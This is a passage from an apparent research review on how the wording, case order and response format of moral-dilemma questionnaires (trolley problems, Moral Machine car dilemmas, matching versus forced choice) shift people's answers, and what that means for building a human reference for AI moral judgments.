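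The person in the scenario can make a larger difference than the verb. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz told some participants that "you" were standing at the switch and others that it was "John". In the first group, 65 per cent said that throwing the switch was permissible, compared with 90 per cent in the second. Demaree-Cotton also reports a 2013 study of a case in which shooting one villager would save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19 per cent thought that "you" were obliged to shoot and 53 per cent thought that "Jim" was. The difference was reversed among philosophers, at 36 per cent for "you" and 9 per cent for "Jim".

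Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is mere rewording. People know much about their own motives, abilities and likely distress, and nothing about John's, and some of that knowledge is morally relevant. Her argument explains why the answers differ, but not why philosophers and other people differ in opposite directions. Either way, nobody building a human reference can assume that people who judged what a car should do in the Moral Machine would give the same answers about themselves at the wheel.

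### Asking whether to act or whether to refrain

Question polarity is which of the two options a "yes" selects. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate needs help. "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" pose the same choice, so if 60 per cent of people say yes to leaving, 40 per cent should say yes to staying. If only 35 per cent do, 65 per cent have chosen to help, and reversing the polarity has moved the result by 5 points.

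*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) used questions with opposite wordings. In its third study, 491 participants judged everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Their answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. In an earlier study in the series, 474 people's answers to reworded moral dilemmas also stayed relatively stable, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The language models in the Reddit study had gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) still finds biases tied to the form of the answer in ten newer models.

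Shifts in single dilemmas could be larger than the average, but the average suggests that a reference built from yes-or-no questions can use either polarity without changing people's answers much.

Polarity is easy to confuse with omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. In an example from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In one version, the friend will do it only if you say so, and the question is whether you will tell them to. In the other, the friend will do it unless you intervene, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

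A person who says no both times has no stable preference about the deer. They may be avoiding intervention, or they may simply favour the word "no". To tell these apart, an experimenter has to keep the default outcome the same and reverse only the question, as in the roommate example. The two versions also differ in more than wording. Many people think it matters morally whether someone causes a death or allows it, so different answers need not violate description invariance.

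### Answering in a foreign language

Answers can also change when a dilemma keeps its meaning but is presented in another language. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples totaling 9,672 people and found that people give somewhat more utilitarian answers, such as accepting one death to prevent five, when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. The average effect was g = 0.23 (Cohen's d corrected for small samples), which is a shift of about 10 percentage points in a two-way choice near an even split.

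The effect depends on the dilemma. It was 0.32 for personal dilemmas, in which the agent harms somebody directly, for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. For impersonal dilemmas such as the switch, it was 0.11, which Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Among the impersonal dilemmas, the effect was 0.05 when people chose between two options and 0.27 when they answered on a scale with more points. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) confirms the effect for footbridge dilemmas and finds that people who know the foreign language better are less likely to make the utilitarian choice. A review of 57 studies, *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), also finds that proficiency affects answers to personal dilemmas but rarely to impersonal ones.

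The car dilemmas resemble the impersonal, two-way kind, so second-language readers should distort the dilemmas' weights very little. Ratings of statements about harming innocent people are more vulnerable to this distortion, and an English questionnaire that recruits online from many countries will reach many second-language readers.

### Which wording choices matter most

The table puts these effects on one rough scale. The values of d for percentages use the same conversion as before, and those for adjectives assume a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is typical of answers to a single vignette.

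| Change | Shift in human answers | Approximate d | Changes the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" or a named stranger as the agent | 25 to 34 points | 0.9 | Arguably |
| "Kill" or "save" | 1.43 on a scale from −5 to +5 | 0.4 | No |
| Foreign or native language | About 10 points | 0.2 (0.3 in personal dilemmas) | No |
| "Wrong" or "blameworthy" | 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 9 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Whether to act or to refrain | 4.6 points | 0.1 | No |
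| With or without "morally" | 0.19 on a scale from 1 to 9 | 0.1 (0.3 for disgusting acts) | Slightly |

The table omits the comparison between "should" and "permissible" because Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal report that the scores differed but not by how much. The second row is the least certain because it is based on one scenario and an assumed spread of answers.

The order of these effects is still a useful guide for anyone building a human reference. They should worry first about who acts in the scenario and whether the options are described as deaths or rescues, and less about polarity or the choice between "wrong" and "inappropriate". In a two-way choice, a shift of 4.6 percentage points in the share picking an option would change an AMCE by about 0.09, while a shift of 25 points would change it by 0.50, as much as the Moral Machine's weight for age.

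A questionnaire fixes all of these choices at once, so their effects could add up or partly overlap. When Demaree-Cotton reviewed the moral experiments, she knew of none that had tested how several frames combine.

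## The order of cases and options

Even when a questionnaire's wording is fixed, an earlier case can change people's answers to a later one. Most of the evidence comes from versions of the trolley problem, and people judge the action in some versions much more harshly than in others.

### Switch, push and drop

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested three versions of the trolley problem on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. In the familiar switch version, diverting a runaway boxcar saves five people but kills one on a sidetrack. In the push version, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In the drop version, pulling a lever drops a person into its path, so nobody has to touch the victim. The death is a side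 effect in the switch version, but in the other two the victim's body stops the boxcar.

Each participant judged the switch case and either the pushing or the dropping case, in random order. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for throwing the switch was 3.2 (mildly good) when people judged it first and 4.2 (very slightly bad) when they judged it second, a difference of d = 0.62. Ratings of the other cases shifted less, and towards approval, when they were judged second, from 5.5 to 5.2 for pushing and from 4.8 to 4.3 for dropping.

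Order also changed how many people saw a moral difference between the cases. When the switch case came first, 24 per cent gave it the same rating as the push case, compared with 45 per cent when it came second. For the switch and drop cases, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. A researcher measuring how much weight people give to the distinction between using a victim and harming one as a side effect would get a different result from each order.

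### Experts, reflection and moral principles

Many philosophers teach these cases, but their order effects were about as large as those of the other academics. The study was big enough to detect a small difference between the two groups. Of the philosophers, 77 per cent already knew the trolley problem and the related theory, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion about it, and 20 per cent considered themselves experts on it. None of these groups showed a smaller effect. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share rating the two cases alike rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the switch case came second, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers. The specialists' larger rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they were less affected by order.

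Thinking for longer did not reduce the order effect either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, along with other versions and descriptions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before the question appeared. These participants took about twice as long as the rest. Reflection did change their answers, as fewer of them rated the two trolley cases alike (39 against 54 per cent).

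Participants also answered two scenarios modelled on the disease problem, one in the gain frame and one in the loss frame. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the first scenario was in the loss frame, and 32 per cent when it was in the gain frame. Among the other academics, 83 and 43 per cent did. The gap was smaller in the second scenario, apparently because people's first choice influenced their second. A within-subjects experiment that pools both positions will therefore understate the effect of the wording on somebody who sees only one version.

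An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), found that order could also affect which general principles philosophers endorse. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming somebody as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Among philosophers who judged the switch case before the push case, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who judged the push case first. Some philosophers seem to have picked a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

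The study also included cases about moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody. Among philosophers, 70 per cent endorsed the doctrine when the order of both pairs encouraged people to see a difference, compared with 28 per cent when both orders discouraged it. This suggests that several small influences within one questionnaire can add up.

The 2015 study did not replicate the order effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine at nearly the same rate in both orders, 59 per cent with the switch case first and 62 per cent with it second. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original without having heard of the earlier research, which is too few to rule out a 16-point effect. The order effect on judgements of the cases is much better established.

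### Objections to the expert studies

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that participants may have learned from the earlier cases. Most of these experiments record an answer after each case, and someone who has just thought about pushing a man to his death may notice a feature of the switch case that they would otherwise have missed. Schwitzgebel replies that philosophers who already know both cases are unlikely to learn anything important about them in a few minutes. He adds that participants answered the question about double effect after seeing every case, so they had nothing left to learn from later ones. This second reply relies on a finding the 2015 study did not replicate.

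Horne and Livengood also point out that perception is subject to order effects, and that nobody concludes from this that people should stop trusting perception. Schwitzgebel agrees that the mere existence of an order effect proves little, and says that its size and frequency matter. He puts the typical shift in his own studies at 10 to 20 percentage points and accepts that most participants may not have been affected.

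Regina Rini says that an expert who has taught a case for years should remember their usual answer, and the order of a questionnaire cannot change that memory. She argues that any philosophers affected by order probably had no settled answer, which is harmless as long as they don't build theories on their reactions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers in 2015 whether they had stable opinions about the cases, partly to test this. Rini doubts that the question identifies the right people, because professionals may not want to call their own views unstable. Schwitzgebel guesses that order would not affect the few philosophers who have published repeatedly on trolley cases, but nobody has tested enough of them to know.

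These disputes matter more for philosophical method than for a human reference. The recorded answer to the switch case depends on what people read before it, whether they learned from the push case or were merely swayed by it.

A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects other than order on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should do it, and the sentence they rated mentioned either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. This wording clearly affected laypeople but had no significant effect on philosophers. Gain and loss framing affected both groups. Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups was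 not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that philosophers have a general advantage.

In one of the five results, Horvath and Wiegmann found that switching between "you" and a named stranger had no reliable effect in either group, and they cite another failed replication. The gaps of 25 to 34 points in older studies may therefore be much too large, and anyone building a human reference has less reason to prioritize this choice.

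### A mostly one-way effect

In the trolley experiments, the order of the cases changes judgments of the switch case a lot but hardly changes judgments of the push case. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) found this pattern in several earlier studies. In one, by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94 per cent of people found throwing the switch acceptable when they judged it first, and 78 per cent when they judged it after the push. Approval of the push was 48 per cent in one order and 46 per cent in the other. In general, people are less likely to approve of a usually accepted case after judging one they condemn, but judging an accepted case first does little to raise approval of a condemned one.

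Wiegmann and colleagues then tried to make the effect as strong as possible. They placed three cases between push and switch so that each case differed only slightly from the next. One uses a trapdoor. In another, the employee diverts a second train with a person inside it to block the runaway train. In the last, the second train is empty but runs over somebody on the way. Fifty participants rated all five cases from 1 (he should not act at all) to 6 (he absolutely should), half starting with the push and half with the switch. A separate group of 100 students judged one case each.

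| Case | Judged alone | In a series starting with switch | In a series starting with push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trapdoor | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Occupied train | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Empty train | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

About seven in ten people approved of throwing the switch when it came first, and about seven in ten disapproved when it came last. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 still objected when they got to the switch. But in the other order, of the 17 people who began by approving of the switch, 11 disapproved by the time they reached the push.

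The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the experiments could have missed a weak effect in the other direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, with more than 1,400 participants, found that pushing and dropping seemed slightly less bad after the switch case. The order effect therefore runs in both directions but is weaker in this one.

### Consistency, emotion or causal focus

One explanation is that people want to treat cases with the same outcomes alike, so they change their weaker judgment to match their stronger one. Most people feel strongly that pushing is wrong and only mildly prefer throwing the switch, so they change their answer about the switch. Another is that the push causes an unpleasant feeling that lingers and makes the next act seem worse.

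Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, proposed that the first case directs people's attention to one result of the act. Throwing the switch saves the people on the main track and kills the person on the sidetrack, but these effects are separate. If the train stopped just before reaching that person, the others would still be safe. People can therefore think of the act mainly as saving or mainly as killing. The push, however, saves people only through the victim's death. Someone who has just judged the push is thinking about killing and can easily see the switch in the same way. Someone who has just judged the switch is thinking about saving, but cannot think of the push as saving people without also thinking of the death that saves them. This resembles Thomas's explanation of "kill" and "save" wording, except that here an earlier case makes one result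 more salient.

The evidence counts against emotion as the main cause of the order effect. Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, had people read an upsetting story, about incest or a neglected child who starved, before they judged the switch case. Neither story changed their ratings, while reading the push case first lowered them from 4.02 to 3.28 on the 6-point scale. In another experiment, people first read a version in which pushing the man would save nobody. They found it repugnant, but it did not significantly lower their ratings of the switch case. The earlier case apparently has to involve a trade-off between lives to have this effect.

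Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, replaced the push with a trapdoor, which should arouse less emotion. The gap between the two cases still depended on order, but only weakly, and neither case on its own shifted by a statistically significant amount. This result is compatible with emotion playing some part.

It is harder to test whether a wish to be consistent explains the order effect. Wiegmann and Okan found that reading the push case lowered ratings of the switch as much as judging it did. People who only read the case had no earlier answer to be consistent with, although they may have formed a silent opinion. Wiegmann and Waldmann tried to reverse the strength of the two reactions by raising the number of people at risk from 3 to 1,000. Pushing then got a rating of 3.08, close to the middle of the 6-point scale, and throwing the switch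 got 4.94, so the rating of the push should have become the easier one to change. The rating of the switch still fell to 3.66 when it came after the push. However, an average near the middle can also come from a group split between firm supporters and firm opponents, so this test is inconclusive.

In the same experiment, when people judged the switch case first, raising the number of lives saved from 3 to 1,000 increased its rating by 0.42 points. Putting the push case first lowered the switch case's rating by 1.13 points with 3 lives at stake and by 1.28 with 1,000. An analyst who used these ratings to infer how much people care about the number of lives saved would find that it affected the ratings less than the preceding question did.

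Several other results favour causal focus. Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote a case in which pushing three people off the track saves them but lets the train hit somebody further along. People approved of this and condemned the ordinary push, but reading one case first did not change how they judged the other. The theory predicts this because each case has a single causal path, which leads first to a rescue in the new case and first to a death in the ordinary push. The one-way order effect also appeared in stories about fires, sharks and poisonous gas, even when the two cases came from different stories. When people rated the switch on a scale from 1 ("killing") to 6 ("saving"), the average fell from 3.95 to 3.13 if they had read the push case first.

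But causal focus does not explain every result. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that dropping a person through a trapdoor became more acceptable after the switch case, although it has the same structure as pushing and so should not have been affected. Mihailov and colleagues also tested cases in which somebody sacrifices one teacup to save five. Diverting a toy train towards the one cup became less acceptable after a case about throwing a cup, but throwing also became more acceptable after diverting.

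*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies with 1,023 people, nearly all of them laypeople. In the first, participants acted as a judge whom a hospital had asked whether a patient could lawfully end his life on its premises so that his organs could save two others. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other. Across the studies, order affected answers to one case in a pair but not the other, and sometimes moved them away from the answers to the preceding case. This is another puzzle, because both a wish to be consistent and the transfer that Wiegmann and Waldmann describe would bring the answers closer together. No current theory lets a questionnaire writer predict how much any two cases will influence each other.

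### The order of options within a question

Order can also matter within a single question. The text may mention the people saved before the person killed, or one option may appear to the left of the other. In research on legal decisions, most experiments have found that later evidence has more influence, though some have found that earlier evidence does.

In surveys, the effect of order also depends on whether people read or hear the options. Readers tend to favour answers near the top of the list, and listeners tend to favour those near the end. A common explanation is that readers stop at the first acceptable answer, while listeners remember the last ones best. These tendencies are usually stronger when people have no firm opinion or pay little attention. They give some reason to expect that the side on which a picture appears will affect choices in a quick website task, but choosing between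 two pictures differs from choosing from a long list, so the direction and size of any bias could differ too.

The Moral Machine guards against position bias by randomizing which side each outcome appears on, but an answer scale that always lists "strongly disagree" first does not.

### What randomising removes and what it averages

Suppose people would spare the younger party in 75 per cent of cases if position had no influence, and that being on the left adds 5 percentage points to an option's share while being on the right subtracts 5. If the younger party always appears on the left, people spare it in 80 per cent of cases and the AMCE for age is 0.60. If the sides are random, the two shifts cancel and the AMCE is 0.50.

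Randomising works less well if some people ignore the question. Suppose one person in ten always clicks on the left and the others behave as before, with no side preference. When the sides are randomised, people spare the younger party in 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 50 = 72.5 per cent of cases, and the AMCE is 0.45. Randomising stops the careless clicks from favouring either party, but they still make age seem less important than it is to the people who considered the question.

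The order of cases is harder to deal with because its effects are asymmetric. Randomising stops the switch case from always following the push case, but the result is still an average over people who saw different cases first. In the 2015 study, that average was 3.7, halfway between the ratings of 3.2 and 4.2 under the two orders. A reader who saw only the average could not tell that order had moved the ratings by one point.

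Averaging the two series also fails to recover how people rate a case on its own. In the experiment with five cases, people rated the switch 4.45 when they judged no other case. The average of the two series is (4.08 + 2.68) ÷ 2 = 3.38, just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. A reference based on this average would show slight opposition to an act that people approved of when they judged it alone. The gap between switch and push would also shrink, from 2.50 points to 1.22. If approved cases raised the ratings of condemned ones by as much as condemned cases lowered the ratings of approved ones, the average across all cases could stay the same, but the gap between approved and condemned cases would still be too small.

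The average also depends on which other cases are in the questionnaire. Adding more cases like the push would probably lower the switch's rating further, even with the same participants and wording. Randomizing the order does not correct for this, just as randomly assigning attributes does not determine what mix of cases an AMCE should average over.

The Moral Machine is probably less exposed to the trolley pattern, because its dilemmas all resemble the switch case and none requires using one person's body to stop the car. Recomputing the weights for each position in a session, as Awad and colleagues did, can also show whether answers drift, but it would miss effects of the preceding dilemma that cancel out on average. Estimating the weights from each visitor's first answer alone would be a direct check, since no earlier dilemma could have influenced it. With 13 dilemmas to a session, roughly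 three million of the website's 39.61 million decisions should be first answers, which is enough for this estimate.

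## The response format

Using only first answers would remove the influence of earlier dilemmas on the Moral Machine's weights, but each answer would still be a choice between two crash outcomes. A visitor who thought that cars should ignore age and gender altogether had no option to say so.

### Adding a neutral option

Bigman and Gray tested how people respond when they have the option to treat both groups equally. They asked 2,352 people, in roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain, how self-driving cars should be programmed. The study had eight questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except humans against pets. About half of the participants had to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

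When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent of people saved women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when that was an option. For age, about 77 per cent chose equal treatment. It was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The two results for gender can be reconciled. If nearly everyone values men and women equally, a forced choice makes them break a tie, and most may break it the same way. In that case, the 87.7 per cent is the share of people who lean towards women, however slightly, and not a measure of how strongly they do. Bigman and Gray report that their forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The direction did match, but the preference for women was among the weakest in the Moral Machine, where the two groups usually also differed in other ways.

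In another of their studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only factors such as the number of lives and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent of participants. This is good evidence that people don't want cars to consider all these personal features together, but neither option suited someone who wanted cars to favour children and ignore everything else about the victims.

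### The reply

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the wording favoured the third option, because only the other two used the word "kill". They point out that an equally accurate version of that option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the neutral option was that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). The main exception was lawfulness, with 53.1 per cent now preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

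Awad and colleagues note that the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the two studies on half of the questions. They attribute the fall to the wording, but some of it could come from the change in participants. The first study used samples that resembled the national populations of two countries, and the second used a convenience sample of American online workers.

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could express indifference indirectly. Since each dilemma involved at least two factors, somebody who thought age was irrelevant could decide on other grounds. If millions of people had done this, the weight for age would have been close to zero.

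Awad and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a part of the Moral Machine that they had not previously published. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant treating them equally. They analysed the final positions set by 585,531 users, more than 99 per cent of those who saw the page.

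The slider results matched the forced choices on every factor except social status. Both methods showed strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians, and weak preferences for staying on course, pedestrians, fit people and women. In the forced choices, people favoured those of high status, but the most common slider position was equal treatment.

This agreement is loose, because it concerns which preferences are strong and which are weak, not their exact sizes. For women and fit people, the most common slider position was also equal treatment, as Bigman and Gray would have predicted. The disagreement is about age and obeying the law.

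The sliders were not an independent test either, because each one started at a position the software had estimated from the same user's earlier choices. More than 99 per cent of users moved at least one slider, but only 190,862 people, about a third, moved the least adjusted of the nine. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only sliders that people had moved. But the starting position may still have influenced where people left those sliders. Users had also just made 13 forced choices and may have wanted to appear consistent.

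Bigman and Gray show that a forced choice cannot distinguish a firm preference from a tie-breaker, and that the difference is very large for gender. An AI model that ignored gender would depart from the forced-choice reference but do what more than nine in ten of their participants wanted. Awad and colleagues show that the size of the majority for equality depends on the response format, and that many people still favour the young when they are free to choose equality.

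### Several ways to treat people equally

Suppose a self-driving car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. The phrase "treat equally" doesn't settle which of them the car should hit. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics must not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for hitting the woman or the man, but it doesn't determine the choice between them.

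The car therefore needs a further rule. It could choose at random, alternate between the two groups from one accident to the next, or always stay on course. Staying on course kills the woman because she happens to be in the way. She does not get an equal chance of surviving, but her gender plays no part in her death. These rules can also conflict with saving more lives. If three people are on one side and one is on the other, a random choice gives the three no better chance than the one.

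Paulo and colleagues offered 102 people these rules as the third option in dilemmas about age, status and gender. Participants chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant a random choice, and 61 per cent when it meant alternating. People who answer "equal treatment" can therefore want different rules, and some would reject the one a programmer picked for them.

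The share choosing the neutral option on age also fell well below the figures in the earlier studies.

| Neutral option | Share choosing it, gender | Share choosing it, age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | 98% | 77% |
| Decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features | 93% | 61% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule | 90% | 41% |

The pattern fits the suspicion that a vague, pleasant phrase attracted extra support. But the three rows come from different samples, and the last is small. Paulo and colleagues also think naming a specific rule may have changed the answers, because their participants had no option to endorse equality itself. The wording of the neutral option made a large difference on age, where opinion is divided, and a small one on gender, where nearly everyone agrees.

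### Choosing and stating a number

Researchers can also ask for a number instead of a choice. In a matching task, they leave out one figure and ask people to fill it in so that two options become equally attractive. The answer shows directly how much of one value a person would give up for another.

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared the two methods using a problem about road safety. Participants read that about 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year and that the government was considering two programmes.

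| Programme | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

Programme X prevents 70 more casualties and costs $43 million more, so the extra price is

($55 million − $12 million) / (570 − 500) ≈ $614,000 per casualty avoided

People who value avoiding a casualty at more than this should prefer X, and those who value it at less should prefer Y. When participants had to choose, 67 per cent picked X.

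Other participants did the matching task, in which they filled in a missing value, such as the cost of X. Someone who wrote $26 million would pay $14 million more than the cost of Y to prevent 70 casualties, or $200,000 for each, and should therefore reject X at its actual cost of $55 million. Only 4 per cent of the matching answers implied a preference for X. Most people's choices therefore imply that they value avoiding a casualty at more than $614,000, while almost everyone's matching answers imply a lower value.

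Tversky and colleagues call the general pattern the prominence effect. The more important attribute, here casualties, counts for more in choice than in matching. Their model allows for this by letting the weights depend on the task. If k is the value of avoiding one casualty in millions of dollars, a person compares

k × casualties + cost

for the two programmes and prefers the lower total. A fixed k cannot explain both results, but a k above 0.614 for most people in choice and below it for nearly everyone in matching can.

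The proposed reason is that the two tasks encourage different ways of thinking. A person can choose by deciding that lives matter more than money and taking the programme that saves more lives, which is simple and easy to defend to others. That rule doesn't help them fill in a missing cost, because they then have to consider how many millions preventing 70 casualties is worth.

### The same people, asked twice

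The road safety experiment compared different people, but later studies asked the same people to match two options and then choose between them. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) described two cancer treatments to a sample of Swedish adults. One cost 1 million kronor per patient and killed 1 per cent of patients during treatment. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. Somebody who wrote 1.2 million would be paying an extra 20 million kronor per 100 patients to avoid one death.

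Later in the survey, participants saw both treatments again with their own figure filled in. If they had been indifferent, about half should have chosen each. Instead, 90 per cent chose the safer, more expensive one, as did 94 per cent in a similar problem about a risk of paralysis. Experts on setting priorities in health care did the same in 81 and 86 per cent of cases, so professional experience reduced the effect only a little.

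No individual participant in this study was inconsistent, since someone who is indifferent between the treatments may pick either. The evidence comes from so many people picking the same one, and it covers only those who gave usable figures. In the cancer problem, Persson and colleagues had to exclude nearly half of the 1,217 Swedes, because these participants wrote a cost for the safer treatment that was no higher than the cost of the risky one.

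The best evidence on trade-offs between people comes from Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*. In the matching task, participants compared two medical projects that would treat different kinds of patient. For example, given that one project could treat 100 men, they stated how many women the other would have to treat to be equally attractive. They then chose between the projects with their own numbers filled in. In the first study, 150 Swedes chose at least a month after matching, while in the second, 435 Americans chose immediately.

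The table shows how many people gave equal numbers, which implies that they valued both groups equally, and what those people did when forced to choose. The first figure in each cell is for Sweden and the second for the United States.

| Patients compared | Gave equal numbers | Choice among those who gave equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 88% / 95% | 84% / 82% chose women |
| Compatriots and foreigners | 76% / 81% | 94% / 90% chose compatriots |
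| Children and adults | 31% / 57% | 82% / 88% chose children |
| Existing and future patients | 19% / 15% | 100% / 98% chose existing patients |

Erlandsson and colleagues told participants to flip a coin or roll a die if they found the projects equally attractive, and gave the American participants a link to a random number generator. Most people evidently did not use these methods. Project order cannot explain the result either, since the American study randomised it.

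These results weaken the argument that indifferent visitors to the Moral Machine would have produced a weight of zero. People who had just said that men and women count equally still chose women more than four times out of five. The Moral Machine's dilemmas usually gave visitors another difference to decide on, so this tie-breaker would have mattered less. Still, there is little reason to expect it to disappear.

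Prominence also affected people who did have a preference. Somebody who considers 100 children and 150 adults equally worth saving should be indifferent when choosing between those two groups. But among participants who had valued children more highly in this way, 73 per cent of the Swedes and 83 per cent of the Americans chose the smaller group of children, so their choices implied a higher weight for age than the numbers they had given.

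Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people mainly want to give answers they can justify. Saying that women's lives are worth more than men's is hard to defend, so people write equal numbers. A forced choice rules out that neutral answer, and helping women then seems easier to justify than helping men. This explanation is speculative. Equal numbers may also reflect laziness or a refusal to engage with an unpleasant question.

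### Problems with stated numbers

Matching allows for indifference and gives an exact rate of exchange, but it may not be more accurate, because people often find it confusing. In the Swedish study, a quarter of participants gave numbers implying that adults' lives were worth more than children's, yet all 25 of those who returned for the second task chose to help the children. Some of the quarter probably reasoned that an adult matters 75 per cent as much as a child and wrote 75 where they should have written more than 100.

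The number given in the question may also influence the answer. If one project treats 100 patients, people may start from 100 and adjust too little, which would pull their answers towards equality. On this account, the choices reveal an existing preference that matching understated.

Matching can even give opposite results depending on which figure participants fill in. Erlandsson and colleagues also tested a dilemma about two diseases, one affecting 1,000 people and the other 200. Most participants valued patients with the rarer disease more highly when filling in the number of patients to be treated, but most valued patients with the more common disease more highly when filling in the chance of survival after treatment. The researchers dropped this dilemma from their main analysis, but it is a reason for caution about using stated numbers as a human reference.

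The gap between choice and matching did not appear in every case. In one dilemma, one project raised patients' chance of survival from 0 to 40 per cent and another raised it from 30 to 70 per cent. Most Swedish and American participants favoured the second project when matching. When choosing, 79 per cent of the Swedes favoured the first, but the Americans split almost evenly. The prominence effect therefore seems most dependable when one attribute is clearly easier to defend than the other.

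### Judging cases together or separately

Matching tasks and car dilemmas both show two options side by side, which psychologists call joint evaluation. A questionnaire that asks people to rate one act or statement at a time uses separate evaluation. People can rank the same two options differently under joint and separate evaluation.

In a standard example, one job offer pays you and similar candidates $75,000, while another pays you $85,000 but pays the others $95,000. Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) explain in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* that people tend to rate the job with equal pay more highly when they see one offer at a time, but to prefer the one that pays them more when they see both.

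Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, describes an explanation based on how easy each attribute is to evaluate. Unequal pay seems unfair without any comparison, but it is hard to tell whether a number is large without seeing another. In one experiment he cites, people who saw a single appeal would donate no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100. People who saw both numbers would donate almost twice as much for the larger one.

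An attribute can influence people who don't think it should matter. A name and a photograph make it easier to feel sympathy for a patient, but few people believe that they make the patient's life more valuable. Erlandsson cites a study in which the result depended on the response format. One identified child attracted larger donations than a group of identified children when each person read only one appeal. The two appeals received equal amounts when people judged them together, and people forced to choose picked the group more often.

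Erlandsson compared response formats more systematically in ten experiments, in which 9,187 people rated medical projects, divided money between them or chose one. People expressed a preference for helping women only when they had to choose. These results agree with those for matching and for the neutral option in the car dilemmas, and they show that seeing men and women side by side produces the preference only when people cannot treat them equally.

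Other preferences were more robust. People preferred saving fewer lives now to saving more in the future, but they did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones. A forced choice therefore does not exaggerate every departure from counting lives equally.

Seeing options together can also change how people perceive them. *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit* (Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic, 2019) compared people who saw two charity appeals together with people who saw them separately. Those who saw them together perceived a greater benefit from the cause they considered more important, and a lower cost, whatever the actual costs. Seeing the appeals together apparently changed how large the benefits and costs seemed, as well as how much weight people gave them.

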